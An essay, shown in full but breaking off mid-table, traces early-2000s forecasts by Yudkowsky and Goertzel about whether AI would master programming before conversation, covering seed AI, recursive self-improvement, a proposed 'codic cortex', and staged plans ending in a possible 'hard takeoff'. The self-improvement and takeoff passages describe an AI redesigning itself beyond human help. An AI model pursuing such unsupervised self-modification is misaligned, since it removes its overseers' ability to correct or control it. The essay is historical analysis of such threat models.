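# Programming before conversation: the order of abilities that early AGI forecasts expected, and the order that came

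## What was being forecast, and what "first" can mean

Around the year 2000, a few people who hoped to build a self-improving artificial intelligence expected it to master source code early and human language late. Others in the same small circle expected it to follow what people told it long before it could do much to its own code. The systems that arrived some twenty years later learn from an enormous body of human writing, and their skill at programming developed from that learning.

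In an email exchange in June 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel disagreed about the order in which an AI would gain abilities with code and language. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, and Goertzel was designing an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel (2002), in *RE: Seed AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI's understanding of source code would "run well ahead of its understanding of human language at any given point", because the AI lives right next to code while language is "in another galaxy". Goertzel thought this was backwards. He wrote that an AI would be able to comprehend human knowledge well before it could drastically modify its own source code to make itself far more intelligent. Yudkowsky's view is the code-first forecast, and Goertzel's is the language-first forecast.

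In these two statements, Yudkowsky compares understanding code with understanding language. Goertzel compares understanding language with drastic self-rewriting, which is much harder than understanding code. Both statements would be right if a machine learned to program, then to talk, then to redesign itself. Goertzel does contradict Yudkowsky elsewhere in the same message, where he adds that source code is "much much more complicated than human language" and that coding takes more advanced mental habits than talking does. Anyone who scores the forecasts still has to say which comparison they are scoring.

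### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It starts below human ability and improves from there. LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, credits him with the term and defines it more narrowly, as an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to work across many domains as people do) that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. In the 2002 paper, however, Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages, because a machine needs some intelligence before it can improve itself.

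Plenty of software gets better with use, but a recursively self-improving system also "gets better at getting better" (Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*).

A hypothetical machine has a memory that stores its past attempts at problems and a planner that decides what to try next. It can edit both. The machine finds that every lookup in its memory reads through all the records from the beginning, so it writes an index, and lookups now take a hundredth of the time. The planner used to have time to consult ten past attempts before each decision. Now it can consult a thousand, which is enough to reveal a pattern that ten did not: plans mostly go wrong when they leave the hardest step until last. The machine rewrites the planner to begin with the hardest step. It could not have made this second change without the first. Since the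 planner also plans the machine's work on itself, a third change should be easier than the second.

Yudkowsky's early design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, relies on steps of about this size. In a passage quoted in the mailing-list reply *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, the paper argues that a machine could improve one module at a time, by some clear measure, and let the gains add up. It would then never need to face the circular task of "making myself more intelligent".

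Yudkowsky called human culture a weakly self-improving process, because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge ever faster but leaves their brains unchanged. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains improve whatever is doing the improving. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of such a process. In the summer of 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, as writing that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

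### How few people made the forecast

Very few people made the code-first forecast, and the written record of it comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky. It developed on the Extropians list, a 1990s mailing list for people who looked forward to technology remaking the human condition. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as members, so the audience was serious. In June 1999 a reader there asked Yudkowsky whether he had started to build "this beast". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that he first had to ensure that there was an Internet capable of running it and a programming community capable of coding it. *The Plan to Singularity*, which appeared in January 2000, describes itself as the first attempt to sketch a complete path to smarter-than-human intelligence and remarks that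 "it has no competition". That May, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced a new version of the design paper with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

The design gave the machine a codic modality, a sense for program code that would pick out features in the code much as the visual system picks out edges. One member of the list, Finney (2000), was not persuaded, and wrote of this idea in *Re: SITE*, "I have never understood this."

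The second forum was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to February 2000. The list was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. Yudkowsky founded it with the couple Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant safe and well disposed towards people.

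The institute was small. Its research fellowship paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year, and the Atkinses added rent-free housing. Yudkowsky (2002) appealed for new donors in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* because the Atkinses could no longer pay. Eighteen months later, Emerson (2004) reported in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, that the project to build a seed AI had "two confirmed team members", one of them Yudkowsky. The bulletin lists gifts totaling roughly $9,000 for March and April of that year.

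Goertzel, though a critic, also had close ties to Yudkowsky and the institute. He co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization*, and according to Timelines, he became the institute's director of research in 2007. So there is no school of forecasters here whose views could be averaged, and the code-first forecast carries little weight as expert opinion. It is interesting for the reasons behind it, which we can test against later evidence.

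### Three abilities

People in this debate tend to conflate three abilities. Programming competence means writing, understanding and repairing software for a stated purpose. Goal-directed self-modification means changing one's own code or training to become more capable. Conversational ability means holding an open-ended exchange in human language.

An optimizing compiler improves code without any understanding. It translates a programmer's source code into instructions for the processor and rearranges them to run faster. It applies the same rearrangements whether the program computes wages or orbits, and if the program computes wages incorrectly, the optimized version produces the same incorrect results faster. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky judged that a compiler may make many improvements, but none of them is an improvement in design or a self-improvement.

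Running the compiler on its own source code does not help either. Yampolskiy expects an optimizer that does this to gain perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The figures are illustrative, but the reason for the pattern is solid. Each pass makes the optimizer faster but gives it no new optimization techniques, so the gains stop once the existing techniques have made all the improvements they can. Such a system can improve code, including its own, without being competent at programming in any full sense and without a path to greater ability.

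These abilities also occur in other combinations. Some computer viruses constantly rewrite themselves to escape detection, which is self-modification with no gain in capability. Most people can converse but, as Goertzel points out in the 2002 exchange, cannot code. Human programmers can do both but cannot edit their own neurons, which Yudkowsky jokingly attributed to evolution having had too little time.

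Self-modification is the hardest of the three to define, because it can happen at different levels. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) quotes Goertzel distinguishing the kind that happens in a human brain, where the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed. If that kind counted, every student would be a self-modifying system and the forecast would be trivial. The 2002 dispute was about a deeper kind, in which a machine deliberately reworks the mechanisms of its own thought.

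Humans and AI systems may also design better AI together, which Yampolskiy calls indirect recursive improvement. An AI that writes some of the software for training its successor, on the instructions of human engineers, shows programming competence. Whether it is modifying itself depends on whether the successor counts as the same machine, and on how much of the purpose came from the engineers. AI research automation, the share of the work of building better AI that AI systems do themselves, is a measure that avoids both questions.

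### Four ways to date an arrival

Which ability came first depends on the threshold used to date each one. Four thresholds are in common use, and they can give dates many years apart.

| Threshold | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| First useful performance | Drafts a short piece of code that saves a programmer time, even after corrections | Answers routine questions well enough that people come back |
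| Average human level | Does as well as a typical adult, or as a typical working programmer | Keeps up an ordinary talk as well as a typical adult |
| Expert level | Matches experienced engineers on large, unfamiliar programs | Matches a good teacher or negotiator |
| Reliable under adversarial testing | Holds up when testers pick inputs to break the code and reviewers hunt for security holes | Holds up when the questioner is trying to expose confusion |

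The choice of threshold can by itself determine which ability comes first. The average adult converses well but cannot write a program, so a system that produces ten correct lines of code already exceeds the average human at programming. If average human performance is the threshold, programming therefore comes first almost automatically. Comparing the system with working programmers removes this distortion, but it means judging programming against a selected group and conversation against the general public.

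Adversarial testing also favors programming coming first, but for a different reason. A questioner who may raise any subject can ask the machine to explain why a given program crashes. If passing means answering as well as a person who knows the subject, no machine can pass the conversation test before it can program. The standard of first useful performance can instead be too lenient. If the bar is low enough, a compiler meets it, so programming had already come first before either forecast was made.

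Goertzel used "language" to mean "acceptably communicative" processing, with decent understanding and the ability to ask questions about unfamiliar domains. He expressly excluded imitating a human speaker, which he expected only well past human-equivalent intelligence. His threshold therefore falls somewhere between the first two rows of the table. Yudkowsky's claim is harder to place. He said "at any given point," which means programming would be ahead of conversation at every stage of development. Checking this would require a common scale for the two abilities, which neither man offered in the exchange.

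*Levels of Organization* does contain a conversational test. Yudkowsky proposed to call an AI "infrahuman", meaning of the same basic character as human intelligence but well below it, if people who talk to it recognize it as a mind. A machine that could not communicate even in a primitive way, and could not learn to, would not qualify. He therefore made conversation a requirement for counting as a humanlike mind, though he expected an AI's skill with code to be ahead of its skill at conversation.

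"First" can also refer either to the order in which a single AI gains abilities or to the order in which abilities appear across successive AIs. Yudkowsky was describing a single AI as it develops, but the record since then is mostly of successive systems from different companies. A claim about one order can be false while a claim about the other is true.

### The terms for the systems that came

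A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the fragment that followed and changes the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Program code is also text, so one model can learn English and a programming language by the same procedure.

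Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses a huge collection of existing text and code. It teaches the model to continue documents of every kind. Later, smaller stages train it to answer questions or complete tasks. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task many times and an automatic check scores each attempt, for instance by running a program's tests. Training then makes outputs like those that scored well more likely.

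On its own, a model only produces text. A scaffold is the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold for programming might give the model a bug report, run the commands the model writes, return the error messages, and repeat until the tests pass.

For a system made of these parts, "its own source code" has no single plain meaning. Yampolskiy, who worried about what the "self" in recursive self-improvement could be once a system had replaced most of its code, suggested reading the phrase as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". That suits a machine whose abilities sit in code that it can read, which is the kind of machine the code-first forecast assumed. The program that runs a language model is short compared with the weights, and reading it reveals little about what the model can do. A model might rewrite its scaffold, write better training software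 for a successor, or generate material for the successor to learn from, and these changes differ considerably in how deeply they alter a system.

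## Why source code was thought to be a machine's native domain

A computer program can read its own source code as easily as any other file, but it gets human language only when people supply some. Between 1998 and 2002, Yudkowsky drew two ideas from that difference. One was that programmers could give a machine a sense for code, comparable to human sight. The other was that code is an easier subject to learn than language. The second idea could be true even if the first was false, because a machine might find code easier to learn without a special sense for it.

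Yudkowsky (1998) described a sense for code in *Singularity Analysis*, while answering the philosopher Max More, who doubted that a human-level AI would turn at once into a far more intelligent one. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine learning geometry, or rotating a solid object in their heads, without a visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. He thought that human programmers were in that position, and that a machine with a "codic cortex" would directly perceive assembly code, a notation very close to the processor's own instructions, both while writing it and while it ran. Such a machine would need a programming language no more than a person needs formal geometry to see a box, and it would find its mistakes very easily.

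More's challenge also prompted the first long version of Yudkowsky's design. Yudkowsky (1998) announced it that September in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and the contents list had the heading "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing". He kept this order, with invention last, in his later accounts.

### Code as an environment

In June 1999 a reader of the Extropians list asked whether an AI would learn in a simplified toy world or start with three-dimensional vision and natural language. Yudkowsky answered that an AI does need a sensory environment to ground its thoughts, but that code already gives it one richer than any human has ever seen. The reader had also asked about David Marr, a vision scientist who described how the visual system gets from a flat image to solid objects through an intermediate stage, the "2½-D" sketch. Yudkowsky wanted a "2.5D" stage for programs instead.

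Yudkowsky's answer does not mention natural language by name. It implies that a seed AI could start learning without language, but does not indicate how hard language would be to learn or when the AI would learn it. In a message that Yudkowsky answered in April 2001, Jim Fehlinger complained that he could not tell whether the design treated language as what intelligence is made of or as a by-product of it, and that he found vague hints of both.

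A month later, the reader of 1999 raised the doubt that it seemed circular and empty for an AI to optimize its code in order to get better at optimizing its code. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds circular only when described in general terms. A real design has many parts, such as one that analyzes causes and one that combines elements into new designs. Each part faces its own subproblems, and the AI can see which ones it handled badly. He pointed to Eurisko, an earlier program that revised its own rules of thumb. He thought other environments were unnecessary but would be useful as sources of analogies, much as hackers learn programming languages they will never use.

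This answers the charge of emptiness better than the question of what "optimal" means, because somebody still has to decide what counts as doing well on a subproblem. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky left that decision to the human programmers, at least early in the AI's development.

By then he had also stopped relying on code as the AI's whole world. The 2002 paper recommends placing the AI in virtual environments and suggests three senses that a very primitive AI might have. The easiest to build would perceive billiard balls moving under Newton's laws, the next a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and the hardest a type of interpreted code. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a sense for code was "not likely to be attainable in the early stages". The two passages are compatible if an early AI perceives only a simple teaching language and a later one perceives the code it runs on. Even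 so, they fit poorly with a forecast that understanding of code would run ahead "at any given point", because an AI that had so far learned only about billiard balls would understand neither code nor language.

The forecast was also partly a plan, because the specification of a seed AI included skill with code. Someone building a different kind of AI could expect abilities to emerge in a different order without disagreeing about how hard coding is.

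### Seeing code before writing it

Yudkowsky (2000) gave the fullest account of the codic modality in *What is a codic cortex?*, dated 24 May 2000. "A codic cortex doesn't write code," he wrote. "It sees code." He wrote that he meant the analogy with vision exactly. Human vision detects contrasts between neighboring points and builds them up into edges, but it does not design anything. A person thinks about what a sharp edge might be good for only afterwards. The codic modality would treat a program the same way.

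The features would range from very small to very large. A pointer is a variable that holds the location of some data in memory. A null pointer holds no location, and a program that follows one will usually crash. If a line of code follows a pointer without checking it first, the AI would notice this the way a person notices an edge. It would also notice when the rest of the program guarantees that the pointer is never null, which makes the missing check harmless. The largest features would include modularity, the degree to which a program divides into parts that a programmer can change separately. The modality might register modularity, and even something like elegance, without having either as a goal.

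Yudkowsky thought this description was still too "crystalline", his word for the brittleness of ordinary software. To get closer to real perception, he suggested running each line of code on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. The AI would then have a statistical picture of what each line does.

His example was a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human programmer reads it line by line, recognizes a conditional and a recursion (a procedure that calls itself), and works out that together they search through possible moves. The programmer then builds a kind of logical argument that the whole program plays the game. Such arguments are easy to get wrong, which is why programs need debugging. Unless the program is very small, the programmer also loses track of the code itself and starts to reason about what he believes it is supposed to do. The AI would see all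 the code and its features at once, up to the limits of its working memory.

Yudkowsky did not work out what the random inputs would reveal, but a simple case illustrates it. Suppose that the program contains eight tests for a winning line, one for each row, column and diagonal, and that each of the nine squares is equally likely to hold X, O or a blank. A test succeeds if its three squares all hold X or all hold O, which has a probability of 2 × (1/3)³ = 2/27, or about 74 times in a thousand random boards. Because all eight tests succeed at about the same rate, they would stand out to the AI as a group before it knew anything about games. Now suppose that the programmer mistyped one test, so that it checks the second square twice instead of checking the third. This test succeeds whenever the first two squares hold the same mark, which has a probability of 2/9, or about 222 times in a thousand.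 The AI could see the bug as a break in the pattern before it knew what the tests were for.

Concepts would come after perception. The AI would learn that all these features correspond to one abstract shape, which people call tic-tac-toe. It would need to know that shape before it could imagine code that fit it and write its own program. A month later, Yudkowsky gave the same order as a plan for building an AI that could redesign its own source code, starting with one that could perceive a single function. The steps were to code the modality, train the concepts, and then teach the thoughts.

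When a critic objected that a "codic sensory modality" swamped the usual notion of a sense, Yudkowsky replied that he was using the word in its standard meaning, and that code seems abstract only because humans lack the sense for it. People who regain their sight after long blindness have to reason consciously about what they see, but that does not make vision an abstract subject. He argued that an AI with the right modality would see that one program was in the style of COBOL and another in the style of Java as directly as people see that one surface is smooth and another wavy.

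Yudkowsky required a sensory modality to support the forming of concepts. A spreadsheet handles budgets well but does not meet this requirement. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined individual boards but, as far as Yudkowsky understood, would not detect a feature that recurred across all the boards it searched. A modality is useful only within a larger mind that can think about what it perceives, so Yudkowsky did not intend the codic modality as a way to avoid building that mind.

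### What a sense for code would have to ignore

Tilting a chess pawn slightly may change the signal from every receptor in a viewer's retina, but the viewer still sees the same pawn. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky took this constancy to be the main job of a sense.

He borrowed his evidence from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on color. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven independent dimensions, so the human eye, with only three kinds of color receptor, cannot tell them all apart. Natural lighting, however, varies in only three ways (from light to dark, from yellow to blue and from red to green), and three kinds of receptor are just enough to correct for this. On this account, color vision trades some ability to distinguish surfaces for the ability to recognize the same surface in different light.

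Yudkowsky's equivalent for code uses the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the thirtieth number by calling itself to find the twenty-ninth and twenty-eighth, and so on down to the beginning. Another starts at the beginning and keeps adding the last two numbers. The two programs may share almost no text, and a computer scientist might well call them different algorithms, but Yudkowsky wanted the modality to perceive them as the same piece of code in two "orientations".

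Written in the obvious way, a recursive program makes 1,664,079 calls to compute the thirtieth Fibonacci number, while an iterative program performs 28 additions. An AI trying to improve its own code has to recognize that the two programs do the same job and that the first is far slower.

A serious objection to this line of thought is that code may contain little that a sense can safely ignore. The eye can treat a painted wall as a single surface without losing anything important, because one square foot is much like the next, but one wrong character in a program can cause a crash or let in an intruder. In the extreme case, a program that has been reduced to the smallest possible size has, by definition, no shorter exact description, and it is hard to see what patterns a sense could find in it.

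In his paper, Yudkowsky wrote that a codic modality, or sense for code, that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong kind of information. Human vision beyond the first layer of receptors does not work on every possible arrangement of dots either. It relies on the regularities of the world that people live in. A codic modality would only need to cope with programs written by people, who repeat themselves and follow conventions.

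The single wrong character is more of a problem. Random inputs expose the mistyped tic-tac-toe test because it gives the wrong result on many boards. But suppose a program accepts a 32-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one of the 4.3 billion possible values, perhaps because someone hid a back door in it. A thousand random inputs have about one chance in 4.3 million of hitting that value. To rule out such a fault, the AI would have to reason through the code step by step, and Yudkowsky assigned that work to deliberation, a higher level of the mind than the senses. It seems plausible that a codic modality would make ordinary code much quicker to understand, but much less plausible that it would make careful proof unnecessary.

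### The blind painter

In the last part of *Levels of Organization*, drafted in 2002 and published in 2007, Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to work out where each dot goes. He argued that human programs are fragile because programmers work in a similar way. Human ancestors did not commonly face programming tasks, so evolution gave people no sense for them. The builders of an AI could give it such a sense, which might cover everything from a simplified teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own hardware. That AI would be "native to the world of programming" and "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" before it beat humans at programming.

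He also counted on some advantages that require no new sense. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip performs billions of steps, and a program does not get bored. An optimizing compiler already uses both advantages to improve small details that humans no longer bother with. A sufficiently advanced AI might be as thorough with the higher levels of a design.

The comparison with the blind painter rests on the questionable assumption that human programmers are held back mainly by a missing sense. Nearly everyone has a working visual cortex, but few people can paint well, because painting takes years of practice. Computers draw convincing scenes in video games without a sense of sight. Yudkowsky's own chess example also gives reason to doubt the assumption. He agreed that Kasparov had no chess cortex, only ordinary vision and extremely powerful concepts, and he denied that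 Deep Blue had a sense for chess, yet both played superbly. He could reply that Kasparov could at least apply his concepts to a board he could see, whereas programmers have no comparable view of a running program. Still, if practice can take a person that far in chess, human programmers may be less handicapped than the blind painter, and an AI might also become a strong programmer through practice.

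*Singularity and the codic cortex*, a blog post from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies, disputes a different assumption, that skill at programming can run far ahead of the rest of a mind. The post grants that computers are much faster than people at the bookkeeping side of programming. But the hard part is inventing new concepts and representations and understanding whatever the program has to simulate or analyze, and the post finds no reason to expect the same advantage there. It calls programming "AI-complete", or as hard as general intelligence. If so, a mind is very unlikely to have an organ that is much better at programming than the whole mind is at everything else.

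He supports this with history. Until the early 1980s, AI had a strong subfield called automatic programming, whose researchers wanted to give a machine the same specifications a human developer would get and have it write the program. One of his mentors wrote his doctorate on the last of these projects, at Stanford. In the mentor's view, the field failed because the specifications were in natural language, and nobody could build a component that understood them without first solving the general problem of AI. This is one man's view, reported second-hand, but if he was right, a machine needed to understand language before it could program for other people.

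*Codic Cortex* (Schoon, 2001) quotes Anders Sandberg, another participant in these discussions, on a related difficulty. Suppose a machine is extremely good at running and analyzing algorithms, and someone wants to know how to have a million dollars within ten years. Somebody first has to put the question into a form that an algorithm can solve. Sandberg guessed that the total work of encoding and solving a problem often stays about the same, however it is divided between the two, so brilliance with algorithms would save less effort than one would expect.

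Both objections apply most to ordinary programming, where the software has to serve somebody's purpose, and less to jobs such as making a memory lookup faster, where the AI can measure success without knowing anything about the outside world.

The claim that AI would beat humans at programming early could be checked against later systems. An AI that outperformed professional programmers while clearly lagging behind ordinary adults in most other things would support Yudkowsky. If AIs got better at programming only as they got better at everything else, that would favor the Foresight author. Neither result would be much evidence about the codic modality itself unless somebody built one, or found something like it inside a system that had learned by other means.

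### Yudkowsky's premises of June 2002

In their June 2002 exchange, Goertzel called goal-directed self-modification a harder problem than mastering human language. Yudkowsky found this "extremely odd" and gave five reasons for thinking code was the easier subject, none of which depends on a codic modality. Goertzel quoted them in his reply.

Yudkowsky's first premise was that code allows quick experiments. An AI can change a line, run the program, look at the result and undo the change within a moment. In a conversation it has to wait for an answer, it cannot take a remark back, and the answer may not show whether the remark was a good one. This is probably the most solid of the five premises. Later researchers could test it by checking whether AIs improve faster at tasks that a computer can score automatically. The premise is weaker for self-improvement, because a program's speed can be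 measured in seconds but no quick experiment shows whether a change has made a mind more intelligent.

Yudkowsky also expected the AI to gain experience of code faster than experience of conversation. An AI can run 86,400 one-second tests in a day, but if a person takes thirty seconds to respond to each remark, a full day of talk gives it only 2,880 responses. The comparison assumes that an AI learns language by talking. People have already written down far more language than anyone could hear in a lifetime, and an AI that could learn from that record would not have to wait for replies. Yudkowsky had expressed skepticism about something close to this earlier in the exchange, when he asked Goertzel what kind of algorithm could absorb patterns of thought from a record of human statements. If Goertzel did not know in advance how it would work, he wrote, "I predict that nothing will happen".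 His confidence about the rate of experience therefore depended on his doubt about learning from records, which could be tested by trying it on a large scale.

Another premise was that code doesn't refer to an outside world that the AI cannot see. Understanding the word "dog" requires knowing something about dogs, but an instruction to add two numbers means only what the processor does with it. *Levels of Organization* makes a similar point about the AI's early senses, which would start from accurate information about its small world, whereas human eyes have to reconstruct objects from the light that reaches them. The premise holds for what a program does, but often fails for the program's purpose. A payroll program that uses last year's tax rate may be flawless as code, and only someone who knows about the tax will see that it is wrong. The premise should therefore hold much better for self-contained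 puzzles than for software that serves a business or a laboratory, and comparing AI performance on the two would show how useful the premise is.

Yudkowsky then argued that in programming the AI can find its own solution and does not need the human one. Any sorting program that sorts correctly and quickly will do, however strange it looks. Language offers much less freedom, since a speaker who invents a better word for milk will not be understood. Evidence for this premise would be AI-written programs that work well and look unlike anything a person would write. The AI has less freedom when human programmers have to maintain its code, because they must be able to read it.

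Finally, the AI could think about code with its own concepts, whereas human words often assume a human body and senses, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to them. This premise is the hardest to test because two systems can write the same program while representing it quite differently, so researchers would have to find and interpret the representations inside the AI. They would also need an AI that had not learned from human work, since one that had studied human writing and programs might have picked up human concepts.

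## The sequence of stages that seed AI plans laid down

If code is easier for a machine than language, an AI should learn to program before it learns to converse. Between 1999 and 2002, Yudkowsky described such an order in a plan for an AI industry, in a list of milestones for a private project, and in his paper on general intelligence. He also stated the forecast in one sentence in a June 2002 email to Goertzel. In the longer accounts, he explained what he expected an AI to do with its programming skill, when he expected it to learn to converse, and what conditions he attached to the forecast.

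### An industry built on programming tools

Yudkowsky presented *The Plan to Singularity* as a plan for changing the future, not a forecast of it. He wanted a smarter-than-human AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that someone would otherwise develop nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) first and that a war fought with it might kill everyone. Without a special effort, he guessed, AI would arrive around 2020. He worked out the stages backward, from the finished seed AI to something programmers could start on immediately.

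He thought that a mind was too complex for any one project to write, so he hoped to start an industry that would share the work. Earlier AI ventures had attracted investors by promising to replace human experts, a promise he regarded as a historic failure. He preferred "mundane AI", an unobtrusive tool that would make software cheaper to write and repair. He estimated that information technology took half of all US capital spending, so a tool that cut its costs significantly would find buyers. Work on the tool would also lead toward self-improvement, because an AI that understood its customers' code might eventually understand its own.

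The plan relied on two pieces of software that did not exist yet. Aicore was to be a general framework for AI programs. Flare was to be a programming language in which people and programs could annotate any part of the code, for instance with its purpose. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware".

Programmers would extend Aicore by writing a module for each subject they needed, such as cash flow. The module for source code would be the codic cortex. Yudkowsky mentioned that later versions might include a module for natural language. Adding it to the cash-flow program could let managers question their database in ordinary English. He therefore treated language as one more subject, which the core of the AI could do without. He gave no date for the language module, so the plan does not rule out simple question answering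 before the AI could understand its own code.

The tools would arrive in roughly this order. An early Aicore would look for bugs, move programs from one operating system to another, and adapt software to its user's habits. It would then become part of the editor for writing Flare, where it might help programmers search a large program by meaning. Later it would become part of the language itself, giving Flare "a certain amount of common sense". A programmer could then state a goal and leave the AI to work out which existing functions to call, and the AI would notice if the programmer used a function in a silly way.

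Copies of the AI around the world would also share any useful tricks they found. Yudkowsky worried that they might find all the easy ones in the first two days and then nothing more of interest. He hoped to have the industry running within four years, leaving six years for everything else. He called all his development times wild guesses.

### The self-optimizing compiler and what followed it

The turning point in *The Plan to Singularity* is the self-optimizing compiler, an idea that Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen. This compiler would understand a program's logic well enough to treat the program as a prototype and write different code that did the same job, which an ordinary compiler can't do. It could translate programs from older languages into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. It could also recover readable, commented source code from the machine code in a computer's memory.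 The AI could then understand every part of its own program and start to optimize itself.

The next version, Aicore Three, would have modules that learned to work together without a programmer to connect them. Its builders would document its code in a form it could understand, and it might replace much of that code with its own. The plan is clearest about the order of abilities at this stage. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI might be capable of "all kinds of coding tricks" but could not do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation with a human.

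The comparison is uneven because philosophical conversation is a demanding test of language, while "coding tricks" could cover almost anything. An AI could fit the description and still hold a simple conversation. Yudkowsky also doubted that Aicore Three would be very creative with code. He expected a superbly optimized version of an existing design, perhaps with some new features, rather than an entirely new design with a new purpose.

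Plain-language instructions come after that, at a stage Yudkowsky named "ubiquitous AI". Most everyday programming would then consist of telling an AI what one wanted, as one would tell a person. He was certain that this could not happen before the self-optimizing compiler, because without it the programs would "run like molasses". He did not argue here that English was harder to understand than code. He was not sure that the stage would happen, and he thought the project could do without it. He included it mostly in case someone wanted to talk to *Wired* magazine about it.

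The main route continued to Elisson, the seed AI proper. Its builders would explain every level of the design to it, from the code up to the reasoning behind the theory, and give it better thinking as a goal. If all went well, it would redesign itself past human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected it to pass quickly through the human range, partly because modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. The remark is partly a joke, but he seriously concluded from it that reaching human-equivalent intelligence should bring a sharp jump in programming ability.

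That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his later suggestion that an AI might beat humans at programming before it matched them in general. If programming ability improves sharply at human-level intelligence, an AI just below that level should be noticeably worse at programming. Both claims can be true if a less intelligent AI excels at detailed work on code and the sharp improvement is in inventing new designs. But then the early lead in programming covers only part of what programmers do.

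Yudkowsky soon abandoned much of this plan, though he kept it as a fallback. A notice on the web page, which he last modified in April 2001, describes much of the document as obsolete since the founding of the Singularity Institute. He now thought that a seed AI might need fewer resources, so an AI industry might not be necessary. The new plan had only three stages, and a private team would design the AI without publishing the code for volunteers to improve. It also dropped the commercial debuggers and programming languages, which would have let outsiders see how skilled an AI had become at programming.

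### Three stages in a private project

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted to the SL4 mailing list in August 2001, explained what the private team would have to achieve. GISAI stands for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a work that *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used as its background theory.

In the earliest milestones, which don't involve programming skill, the team gets the parts of the AI to work separately and then to produce one "choreographed" thought together. The programmers choose this thought in advance, but the machinery that produces it is general. Next, to develop the AI's concepts, they might write a concept of "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept is obvious and useful. If the AI forms the concept again by itself, they move on to "three", and eventually to "number", which Yudkowsky expected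 to be extremely difficult.

Meanwhile, the AI's thoughts would become less rigid. They would begin as fixed patterns with a few gaps to fill, then grow into plans or descriptions about as complex as "See Spot run", and finally become as flexible as grammatical sentences. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe during this progression. In the background, a process like Eurisko's would keep improving the AI's rules of thumb without any intelligence directing it.

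Only an AI with free-form thoughts and its own concept of number would move on to the "drop into machine code". It would stop running on the human-written Flare program and rewrite itself in the processor's own instructions, the deepest level at which software can modify itself. In a later exchange, Goertzel contrasted a brain that could add new neurotransmitters with one that could rebuild itself molecule by molecule, and Yudkowsky took the second to correspond to deliberately rewriting source code.

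He grouped the work into three stages:

1. The team works toward general intelligence, while the AI modifies itself unintelligently.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to modify itself, comes to understand its own design, and drops into machine code.
3. The AI's skills, especially in design, rise to the human level, or the team adds computing power, until the AI goes beyond it.

In the last stage, once the AI runs on code it wrote itself, Yudkowsky wrote that the remaining work looks more like teaching than programming. People would tell the AI whatever they knew or whatever it asked for. They would also deliberately train its understanding of design, thinking, and what he called "philosophy", for lack of a better word.

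None of the milestones mentions conversation. An AI that asks for information needs some way to ask, but Yudkowsky did not say whether it would use English or something closer to a database query. His forecast therefore put code ahead of talking with people. It did put one language-like ability first, since the AI has thoughts with the freedom of sentences before it does any serious work on its own code.

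The order was also tentative. Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" for the point at which the AI keeps improving without much human help and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. He advised people to plan cautiously by assuming that humanlike intelligence would come only in the last stage, after a great deal of work, but to assume for safety that a takeoff could begin in either of the earlier stages. He believed he knew how to build enough for a takeoff, but did not know how much of it was necessary. If a takeoff did begin early, the AI might learn human language without the lessons he had planned.

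### Four scales in place of one path

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky replaced the single path with four scales, each divided into "epochs". The scales measure an AI's understanding of code, its ability to improve itself, its share of the development work, and its overall intelligence. An AI can be at different points on different scales, so the columns below do not describe four successive machines.

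| Scale | First epoch | Second epoch | Third epoch | Fourth epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
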